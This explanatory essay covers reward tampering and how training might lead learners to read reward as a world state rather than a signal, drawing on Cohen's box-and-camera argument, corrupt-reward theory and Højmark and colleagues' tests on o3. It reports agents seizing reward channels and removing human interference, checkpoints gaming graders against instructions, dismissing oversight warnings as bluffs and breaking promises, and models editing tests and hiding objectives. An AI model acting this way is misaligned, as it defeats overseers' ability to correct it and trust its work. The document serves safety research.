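# Training methods that push learners toward a distal reading of their reward

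## What does it mean for a learner to read its reward distally?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, takes actions, observes the results and receives a number called the reward signal. The people who set up the training usually want something other than the number, such as a clean floor or working code, and use the number to indicate how close the program has come to it. The program can learn that reward stands for the clean floor or that it stands for the number itself. Either way, it will behave the same as long as the number is accurate, but it can behave very differently depending on which it learned once it can change the number directly.

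### Reward, policy and update

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions: in each situation it assigns a probability to every available action. In a large language model the network itself is the policy, and an action is a stretch of text. Training changes the policy through many small updates. In one common family of algorithms, called policy gradients, the agent takes an action a in state s and receives a reward r, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

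θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that raises this probability, and α sets the step size. A higher reward makes the update raise the probability more. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the policy need not represent where reward comes from.

Other agents plan. They learn a model of how the world responds to their actions, use it to predict what would follow from each course of action, and pick the course with the highest expected sum of future rewards. A planner needs some account of where reward comes from, because it has to predict reward in situations it has never met. Programmers can give a chess program the rules of its world in advance, but an agent acting in the real world has to learn the effects of its actions and the source of its reward from experience.

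### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, explains the resulting ambiguity with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Engineers want an AI to raise the number, so they point a camera at the box, run text-recognition software on the image and feed the result to the learner as its reward. The reward channel is the chain of sensors, people, programs and memory that produces and delivers the reward signal. Here it consists of the camera, the software and the computer memory where the number ends up.

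After a while the learner has a history of actions and rewards and needs a hypothesis that explains them. One candidate is that reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the learner's own computation. Another is that reward equals the number the camera sees, which Cohen calls the proximal model. The names come from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about how a thought can be about a distant object when nearer links in the causal chain would fit it just as well. More generally, the distal reading is that reward stands for some state of the world outside the reward channel, and the proximal reading is that it stands for the signal itself. Other hypotheses fall in between, such as that reward equals the number that travels down the wire after text recognition.

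If nothing has gone wrong, the camera records what the box displays, and both hypotheses fit the history perfectly. They predict different rewards when someone puts a sheet of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1. The distal reading predicts a reward of 0.4, the proximal reading predicts 1, and the learner receives 1.

Since the box is accurate by assumption, a learner that tries to raise the number on it has to improve the world, whereas one that tries to raise the number the camera sees can put a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. This is reward tampering, which means influencing the reward channel so that the signal no longer tracks the intended task. It differs from reward hacking, in which a learner gets high reward through a flaw in the scoring, because the box has no flaw. Cohen therefore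 objects to the phrase "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have fixed the problem.

The distal reading doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Cohen concedes that a learner convinced of it might still seek power to make sure the world goes well.

Real training has the same structure as the magic box example. If a person types in how satisfied they are, the distal reading is that reward stands for the person's satisfaction, and the proximal reading is that it stands for what arrives from the keyboard. When companies train language models, a grader (the automated process or person that scores the outputs) takes the camera's place. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for letting beliefs about what the grader rewards guide behaviour, and finds it in training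 versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

### Why no observation refutes the proximal reading

The central theoretical claim, from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), is that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations can never separate the message from what the message refers to. For example, people may send a large reward to indicate that something about the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

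All the agent's evidence about reward arrives through the reward channel. The proximal reading, on which reward is the number that comes in, therefore fits any number the agent receives. An experiment on the channel, even one that uses only a sheet of paper, can refute the distal reading but can never count against the proximal one. This also limits what a trainer can achieve by choosing the data.

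Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. AIXI is a theoretical learner that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about its world, including the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If a plan exists for seizing control of the key, AIXI would then find the plan and carry it out.

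Getting from the hypothesis to the seizure takes further premises, and Cohen and colleagues present their argument as holding given a few assumptions. Cohen went through six of them on Hear This Idea:

- The learner forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it sees the value of gathering information.
- It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal reading.
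- Testing the readings against each other costs it little.
- Its range of actions is rich enough for some plan to secure lasting control of the reward.
- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, wherever winning is possible.

A learner that meets these conditions runs a test like the one with the paper, discards the distal reading and plans to maximise the number that the camera sees. Holding up a sheet marked 1 would work poorly, because people would notice and switch the machine off. A planner with a long horizon gains from anything that makes its future reward more secure. In Cohen's example, it would act to cut the chance of losing maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million. Its best plan therefore includes removing anyone who could interfere. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to systems too weak to remove those people, since visible tampering would only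 get them shut down.

Cohen acknowledges that the conditions can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game, so the program would never test the alternative. A myopic learner, which cares only about its next few rewards, does not have time for experiments. The 2021 paper describes a design in which the learner shares a sealed room with its operator and cares only about reward it receives before the operator leaves, so controlling the outside world is of no use to it. Cohen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, also treats the danger as dependent on assumptions that designers can avoid. Short horizons and sealed rooms remove the learner's incentive to act on its reading of its reward without changing that reading.

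### Objective, reinforced behaviour and learned hypothesis

A training method meant to favour the distal reading may change any of three things, and researchers' guarantees usually cover only one.

A method can change the objective that a planner maximises, which is the formula it uses to score predicted futures. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the observed reward, which reaches the agent, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task that people want done, and they look for objectives under which a planner gains nothing by tampering. They focus "solely on outer alignment", meaning whether the objective used in training is the right one. Whether a trained network comes to pursue that objective is a separate question, called inner alignment.

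Other methods change the behaviour that updates reinforce. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their supervisor provides approval, a judgement of how good an action is overall, given without waiting for the outcome. They say a learning algorithm has aligned update incentives if, in every state, its average update does not lower the policy's expected approval. They also define incentives for the policy the algorithm eventually settles on, and for this second definition they explicitly set aside exploration and generalisation.

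The learned hypothesis is the reading that best describes what the trained learner pursues when the signal and the task require different behavior. It is what matters once the learner is deployed in situations its training did not cover. Making the objective or the updates distal does not guarantee that the learned hypothesis is distal too.

Engineers could write a planner whose objective scores futures by "the number on the box". The planner applies that formula to its own model of the world, which it built from camera images. If the model's "box" variable actually tracks whatever the camera sees, the planner will reach for the paper while following its formula exactly, because the ambiguity has moved from the reward into the model. If the engineers train a network instead, their chosen objective describes the training, and the network may have learned to pursue something else.

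Updates can also fail to separate the two readings. Suppose the engineers keep watch and deduct reward whenever the learner holds up a sheet of paper. The updates now push against tampering, so the learner stops. It would stop under the distal reading because paper does nothing for the world, and under the proximal reading because paper lowers the number while these engineers are in charge. The difference would appear only when nobody was watching. Højmark and colleagues make the general point that a language model policy that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward, so the training process has nothing to penalise.

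In a well-known experiment, trainers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. The reward was correct, and the updates reinforced behaviour that did collect the coin. The trainers had to move the coin to see what the agent had learned.

What a learner pursues also affects how far its bad behavior generalizes. The essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares a model that pursues reward for its own sake with one that has picked up a set of narrow habits that scored well in training. Both would exploit the same flaws in the scoring during training. But a more capable version of the reward-seeking model would have a motive to find new and drastic ways of getting reward, while the model with narrow habits would be unlikely to produce competent strategies that had no precedent in training.

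Some researchers doubt that learners trained by policy updates form any hypothesis about reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* summarises their view as being that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the network, but the network does not go on to pursue reward. Cohen replies on Hear This Idea that the disagreement is partly about wording, since saying that a chess program believes reward comes from winning describes the same program as saying that it simply wants to win. Anyone who shares the doubt can take "reading" as a description of how behaviour generalises. In this sense, a learner reads its reward distally if it keeps doing the task when the task and the signal call for different actions.

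### Five ways of favouring the distal reading

The five methods below intervene at different points between the world and the learner's behaviour.

- In current reward function optimisation, a planner scores every predicted future with the reward function it holds now, so a future in which it has rewritten that function earns no extra credit.
- With decoupled feedback, the supervisor judges an action other than the one the learner has just carried out, so that an act of tampering does not raise its own score.
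- Training on prediction of the world's state is meant to give the learner a belief state, an internal summary of what it has observed, to which a goal about the world can attach.
- Trainers can randomly disturb the reward channel, so that the signal and the task come apart during training instead of for the first time afterwards.
- Developers can state the goal in natural language, so that the learner does not have to infer from the reward alone what the reward is about.

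## Can training data alone tell the two readings apart?

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should move a learner from one hypothesis towards another. For the two readings of reward, its odds form is:

P(distal | data) / P(proximal | data) = [P(distal) / P(proximal)] × [P(data | distal) / P(data | proximal)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how plausible the distal reading is relative to the other, given the data. The first bracket is the prior odds, which make the same comparison before any data. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed rewards under each reading.

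If the box shows 0.4 and the camera records 0.4, both readings predict a reward of 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 1 whenever the two numbers match, so even a million such episodes would not change the learner's confidence in the distal reading.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fact in a proof about programs that predict what a trusted person will do. One hypothesis describes the person's real habits. Another makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Their predictions have been identical so far, so past data can't change the ratio of their probabilities. The proof uses a prior in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so prior odds of 1000 to 1 mean that the favoured hypothesis is about ten bits shorter than the other.

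Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior, has a similar limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can distinguish two reward functions that would make the expert behave identically, because the data has the same distribution under both.

### One covered camera

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favour of the distal reading, and many honest episodes leave them there. Then a sheet of paper marked 1 falls across the camera while the box shows 0.4, and the learner receives a reward of 1. The proximal reading gave that reward a probability close to 1. The distal reading gave it 0.001, to allow for the occasional glitch. The new odds are:

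1000 × (0.001 / 1) = 1

The learner now finds the two readings about equally likely. If glitches are independent, a second episode of the same kind would put the odds at 1000 to 1 against the distal reading. Even a learner that began at a billion to one in favor of it would be undecided after three such episodes.

Later episodes in which the camera is accurate can't reverse the shift away from the distal reading, because they leave the odds between the two readings unchanged. No episode would favour the distal reading, since the reward comes from the camera.

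### Punishing tampering through the reward channel

Penalizing tampering when supervisors detect it may not fix this. Suppose the learner holds up a sheet marked 1 while the box shows 0.4, and a supervisor overrides the camera and sends a reward of 0. This is evidence against both the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees, which predicted 1, and the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box, which predicted 0.4. It supports the hypothesis that reward is whatever number is finally stored in the learner's memory, and that supervisors send a 0 when they notice a sheet of paper. This hypothesis is even more proximal than the camera hypothesis.

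The supervisor could instead send the correct number, 0.4. The box hypothesis predicts this, but so does the memory hypothesis once the learner knows that supervisors make corrections, so the likelihood ratio returns to 1. A learner that takes reward to be the signal can predict any punishment or correction sent through the reward channel, because each is just another signal.

On Hear This Idea, Cohen considers a variant in which people press a button to mark a reward as wrong. The distal reading stays the same, but the proximal reading becomes a little more complex because it needs a clause saying that the camera's number counts as reward only if nobody has pressed the button. Cohen suggests that many such moves might make the proximal reading so complex that the learner never considers it, and would like to see this investigated. Under the program-length prior, a ten-bit clause would improve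 the odds for the distal reading about a thousandfold, which is as much as one covered camera reduces them. The memory hypothesis needs no such clause if the button works by changing the stored number.

Penalties can still change behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on a signal that they could fill up themselves. In both tasks, the agents relieved their simulated needs this way and left the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more at every setting checked. When a modest penalty was added for self-filling, the agents solved the task. The penalty made self-filling less rewarding, which would deter an agent under either reading.

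### Corrupt-reward decision processes

The distal reading can still fit the data when paper covers the camera if the learner distinguishes the reward it received from the reward it should have received. The learner can then treat 0.4 as the true reward and the reported reward as corrupted by the paper. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this distinction.

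Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A corrupt-reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP, adds a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes:

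R_obs(s) = C(s, R_true(s))

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged elsewhere. The agent sees only the observed reward, R_obs, but its score is the true reward it collects. They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

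With this model, the data can no longer refute the distal reading, but they can't support it either. After the episode with the paper, one hypothesis is that the true reward was 1 and nothing was corrupt, and another is that the true reward was 0.4 and the paper corrupted it. Both predict the observed reward of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 even when the camera is covered.

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this setting. If rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could suffer.

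The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward in each state is 1 − R_true(s), and the corruption function first undoes this flip and then corrupts as before. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves identically. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so an agent that averages 0.9 per step in one world averages 0.1 in the other.

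In the world with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m, an agent that collects G has regret M − G. In the mirror world, the best possible total is t − m and the agent collects t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of that. The robot faces this problem with the shower, because the shower reward may be corrupt, in which case the robot should bake cakes instead, or the cake reward may be the corrupt one.

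Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is unsurprising, since such a sweeping assumption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Their next result is more troubling because its assumptions help the agent considerably. At most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises its estimate of the true reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx recommends something like the second approach, in which reward signals inform a learner about value but do not constitute it.

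Both agents can still do about as badly as possible. When only two of 100 possibly corrupt states are actually corrupt, the worst-case regret is 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The evidence-based agent has the distal reading built in, since it pursues true reward by definition, but it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. It settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of high true reward, and in the worst case a corrupt state displays that value. A learner can therefore have the distal reading and still get little true reward.

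### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. An agent that receives an inflated reward in the shower gets no evidence against it, because every report about the shower comes from inside the shower. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, lets an agent in one state receive a report about the reward of another.

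Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). A decoupled agent receives a report of both rewards in each state, and both reports are (0, 1). If those reports were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1).

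The general theorem assumes that the agent can observe each state's reward either from somewhere known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case a majority vote is always right, since at most q reports can be wrong. The agent can then learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies this assumption only when there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations given in a safe place can satisfy it, and so can stories that describe many situations and reach the agent in many places.

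This is the strongest positive result in the paper, but it holds only if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. A supervisor with a consistent bias about showers would give the same wrong report everywhere and win every vote. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot alter the corruption function, so it does not cover a learner that later takes over the other sources of reports. Finally, the proof assumes an agent that already maximises true reward. The agent learns what the true reward is by cross-checking, but its goal of maximising that reward comes from the designers' definition.

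Other assumptions can replace cross-checking. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true reward varies smoothly between similar states while corrupt reward jumps. Their algorithm looks for states whose rewards differ too much from their neighbours' and replaces those rewards with cautious estimates. In two small gridworlds, a standard agent headed for a corrupt corner and collected a true reward of 48. With the algorithm it collected 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes. The designers had to supply the measure of similarity between states, and tampering that raised rewards gradually would go undetected.

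### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent with no second source of information should optimise less hard. A quantilising agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. If the shower is the only corrupt state and many other states give a high reward, the agent will probably pick one of those.

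With the best threshold, the average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))², where q/|S| is the fraction of corrupt states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06 per step, whereas the two agents described earlier could have regret close to 1. The bound again requires that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld with one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

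| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Quantilising helped a lot when there were several good tiles. With a single goal tile, it helped very little at 0.8, the threshold the theory recommends for this grid. Results also varied widely between runs because each run depended on which tile the agent happened to pick.

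Quantilisation limits the damage from a proximal reading without changing the reading. The agent still ranks states by observed reward, with the corrupt tile highest, but it goes there less often.

A related safeguard, common in training language models, penalises the learner for straying from a trusted "base" policy. Cohen and colleagues show that this can fail when the base policy is itself a Bayesian imitation of people. Such an imitator assigns some probability to people behaving quite differently after an unprecedented event. The learner can therefore wait for such an event and then maximise reward while incurring little penalty. Adding more training data barely helps.

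### What designers can still change

If honest data don't change the odds between the two readings and dishonest data favour the proximal one, designers need another way to favour the distal reading. They can bring in information from outside the channel, which is the aim of decoupled feedback and the related decoupled approval algorithm.

They can also leave the learner's beliefs as they are and change its objective so that it gains nothing from raising the signal by tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) favours a structural remedy of this general kind. It argues that better reward design can address ordinary reward hacking, but that wireheading, another name for reward tampering, requires architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. Removing that control prevents tampering whichever reading the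 learner has.

Another option is to change the learner's prior, or the representation in which it forms hypotheses. A learner that already has a compact internal variable for the state of the room can express "reward is a clean room" as a short hypothesis. A verbal description of the intended goal, given before any reward arrives, could have a similar effect, provided the learner already connects the words with the right things.

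The effect of randomly scrambling the channel is less clear. A learner that reasons by Bayes' rule would treat each scrambled reward like one from a covered camera, so scrambling could strengthen the proximal reading unless the learner can tell which rewards to disregard.

### Is a good prior enough?

The best reply is that a learner can give the proximal reading very little weight without refuting it. Scientists treat the hypothesis that the laws of physics will change next Tuesday the same way, since they can't refute it either. A chess program can discount the proximal reading because winning is by far the simplest explanation of its reward.

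The reply is correct but incomplete. A strong enough prior for the distal reading will survive any amount of honest training, and it can also stop the learner from running the experiment that would change its mind. On Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of a learner that has no reason to test two hypotheses because it considers one a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

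A longer horizon can make a test worthwhile. Suppose the learner gives up one unit of reward to run a test, and discovering that the proximal reading is right would bring an extra half unit on every later step. If the odds against the proximal reading are a billion to one, the test is worth running only if the learner cares about more than two billion steps. At a thousand to one, about two thousand steps are enough.

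The odds are also likely to be less favourable for the systems that people worry about most. A chess program would need to form the concept of a world outside the game before it could represent the proximal reading. A learner whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers already has the concepts it needs, and Cohen points out that it can then represent the proximal reading with little added complexity. Designers can't simply look up the odds implied by a neural network's architecture and earlier training, so they would be relying on a number they don't know.

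A general preference for simplicity may not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The same behaviour fits a planner that pursues the person's goals fairly well and a reversed planner that pursues the opposite goals equally badly, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Some useless descriptions are even simpler, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just acts that way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal, which it can't deduce from observation. Their argument weakens the case for relying on simplicity alone to pick out the intended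 goal, but it doesn't prove that the proximal reading is simpler, because it concerns human preferences and depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

Designers can instead choose a particular prior. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) does this for a learner in a sealed room by penalising models of the world that use more memory. It calls a model benign if, roughly, an episode's reward in the model does not depend on anything the learner's actions in that episode cause outside the room. As the penalty grows, the probability that the learner eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1.

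A benign model can still equate reward with the number that the operator types inside the room, so it need not be distal. But it removes the belief that would make seizing control of the outside world worthwhile. The proof assumes that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

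## How can anyone tell which reading a trained model has learned?

Developers can't read the odds between the two readings directly from a neural network, but they can test the network after training. A useful test puts the model in a situation where the reward signal and the intended task call for different behaviour, as in the example of the sheet of paper and the camera. In small simulated worlds such as DeepMind's REALab, experimenters can count how often an agent tampers. Language models are harder to test because the two readings lead to different behaviour only when the model predicts that the grader will reward something other than what the user or developer wants.

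### Why good behaviour under grading is no evidence

An accurate reward signal is consistent with both readings, so good behaviour under grading doesn't show which one a model has learned. A model that answers honestly may have learned to be honest, or to get high marks from a grader that rewards honesty. Passing a safety test doesn't show which it learned either, because a model that recognises the test can work out what behaviour it rewards.

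Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They take this as preliminary support for the worry that penalties may only teach a model what graders reward.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help show which reading they have learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 saved towards the end of a training run, reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

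A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of which reading it has learned. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. The reasoning is also long and covers many possibilities, so it is often hard to tell which one led to the action.

### Reward hints in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple way to set reward against instructions. The prompt tells the model what kind of number to produce, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt links reward to an odd number. The gaming rate is the share of answers that follow the hint instead of the instruction.

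A late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training had a consistently higher gaming rate than an early one, and a higher rate than the o3 that OpenAI released. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but it ignored the hint when the experimenters renamed the reward "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read, after decoding it step by step in its reasoning.

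The experimenters also told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. When they warned that a human would review its reasoning after any violation, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

Højmark and colleagues tried a more controlled version, in which the prompt states that the grader rewards one coding style and that another authority prefers the opposite. When they instructed the model beforehand to favour a particular authority, the test reliably identified that authority. Without such an instruction, both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader's preference, but the late one did so no more than the early one. How strongly they favoured it also depended on which part of the prompt stated the preferences. Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking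 but can't rank checkpoints by it, since more capable models are more likely to recognise the prompt as a test.

This conclusion rests partly on the result they expected. They distrust the prompt-based comparison partly because it doesn't show the rise that their main method shows. Five other prompt-based tests showed no consistent direction, while the toy environment does show a rise, so the evidence from prompts is mixed.

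### Changing what the model believes about its grader

The main method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, comes from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It changes the model's beliefs through further training, so the test prompt contains nothing suspicious. Here, a belief is a claim that the model repeats when asked and acts on, regardless of its internal workings.

In ordinary synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. In the contrastive version, they train two copies of the same model on opposite claims and compare how the copies behave.

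Most of the claims concern trivial choices in Python programming style: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or a longer for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when something goes wrong. The researchers picked choices with no correct answer so that a model would have little reason of its own to switch.

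For each claim, the researchers write a description of a fictional world where it is true. A language model extracts individual facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, totaling roughly 10 million tokens (word fragments). The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the trained model might then simply imitate the example. The researchers then train a copy of the model to predict the documents' text one token at a time.

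The first experiments used documents about one authority at a time, and they failed to show which reading the model had learned. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership received documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. It was still trying to please leadership, but its behaviour looked like obedience to the EU.

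Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would also spoil a test for reward-seeking, because a model that wants to serve users might see that graders reward comprehensions and infer that users like them.

Two copies of the model learn from documents that the grader and users prefer opposite coding styles. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. A shift towards the grader's style then can't be a way of serving users, because users prefer the other style.

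### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, and D is the other authority. R is the share of a copy's valid answers that show f. The first term comes from the copy that learned that the grader prefers f, and the second from the copy that learned that the other authority prefers it.

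The table shows the gap for three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Leans towards users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Always likes comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Percentage points can hide a large effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. The gap for the first imaginary model becomes ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.3 / 0.7), or about 2.2. A rise from 95% to 99% is only four points, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1, a log-odds gap of about 1.7.

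A gap of zero could mean that the model cares about neither authority, that it cares about both equally, or that it failed to recall the documents during the task.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, the researchers trained three models from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they instructed the original model to act for the chosen authority in workplace scenarios where the three authorities disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the reasoning in those attempts rewritten so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and trained on the result.

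On short Python problems, every gap favoured the authority that the test model had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model's gap on comprehensions was 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

The user-pleasing model did less well, as its average gap still leaned slightly towards the grader on the three other sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the test model, because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before they trained it, and training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. This is plausible, but it suggests that a change in the gap is more informative than its sign. The test models may also have learned fairly shallow habits from a small amount of training, which would be easier to detect than a preference formed over a long reinforcement learning run.

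### Training that rewards exploits

Two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for code that passed automated tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

A model can engage in reward hacking without being a reward-seeker. It may have learned a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests, without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeker can also behave perfectly wherever the scoring is sound.

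The reward-hacking training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points on gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 on Kimi K2.5. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, averaged over three alternatives to the grader: users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. Redwood already had the impression that the training affected the gpt-oss model more strongly.

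The invented documents never mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models became more willing to write whichever kind of loop the grader supposedly liked. The result suggests that rewarding particular exploits also strengthened a broader tendency to please graders.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced such a tendency in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 fictional errors made by reward models, which are programs trained to imitate human ratings. One error was to prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors.

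The model began to exploit the other five errors as well, along with new errors it first encountered in news articles in the prompt. Versions not trained on the invented documents did this much less, so the model was apparently using its knowledge of what reward models score highly.

The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. The successful teams identified the objective by finding the invented documents, an explicit clue that an ordinary training run may not contain.

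### What happened during o3's training

The most important results come from four checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, that OpenAI carried out to make o3 more capable. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

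On average, the grader's gap over each of its three rivals grew between the first and last checkpoints, with an estimated probability of growth of 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that the model had just become more responsive to anyone the documents described.

The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 0.171.

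The researchers then replaced the style choices with a choice between honesty and completing the task. In their main test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding assignment. A supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model must break its promise to finish the assignment. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
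|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

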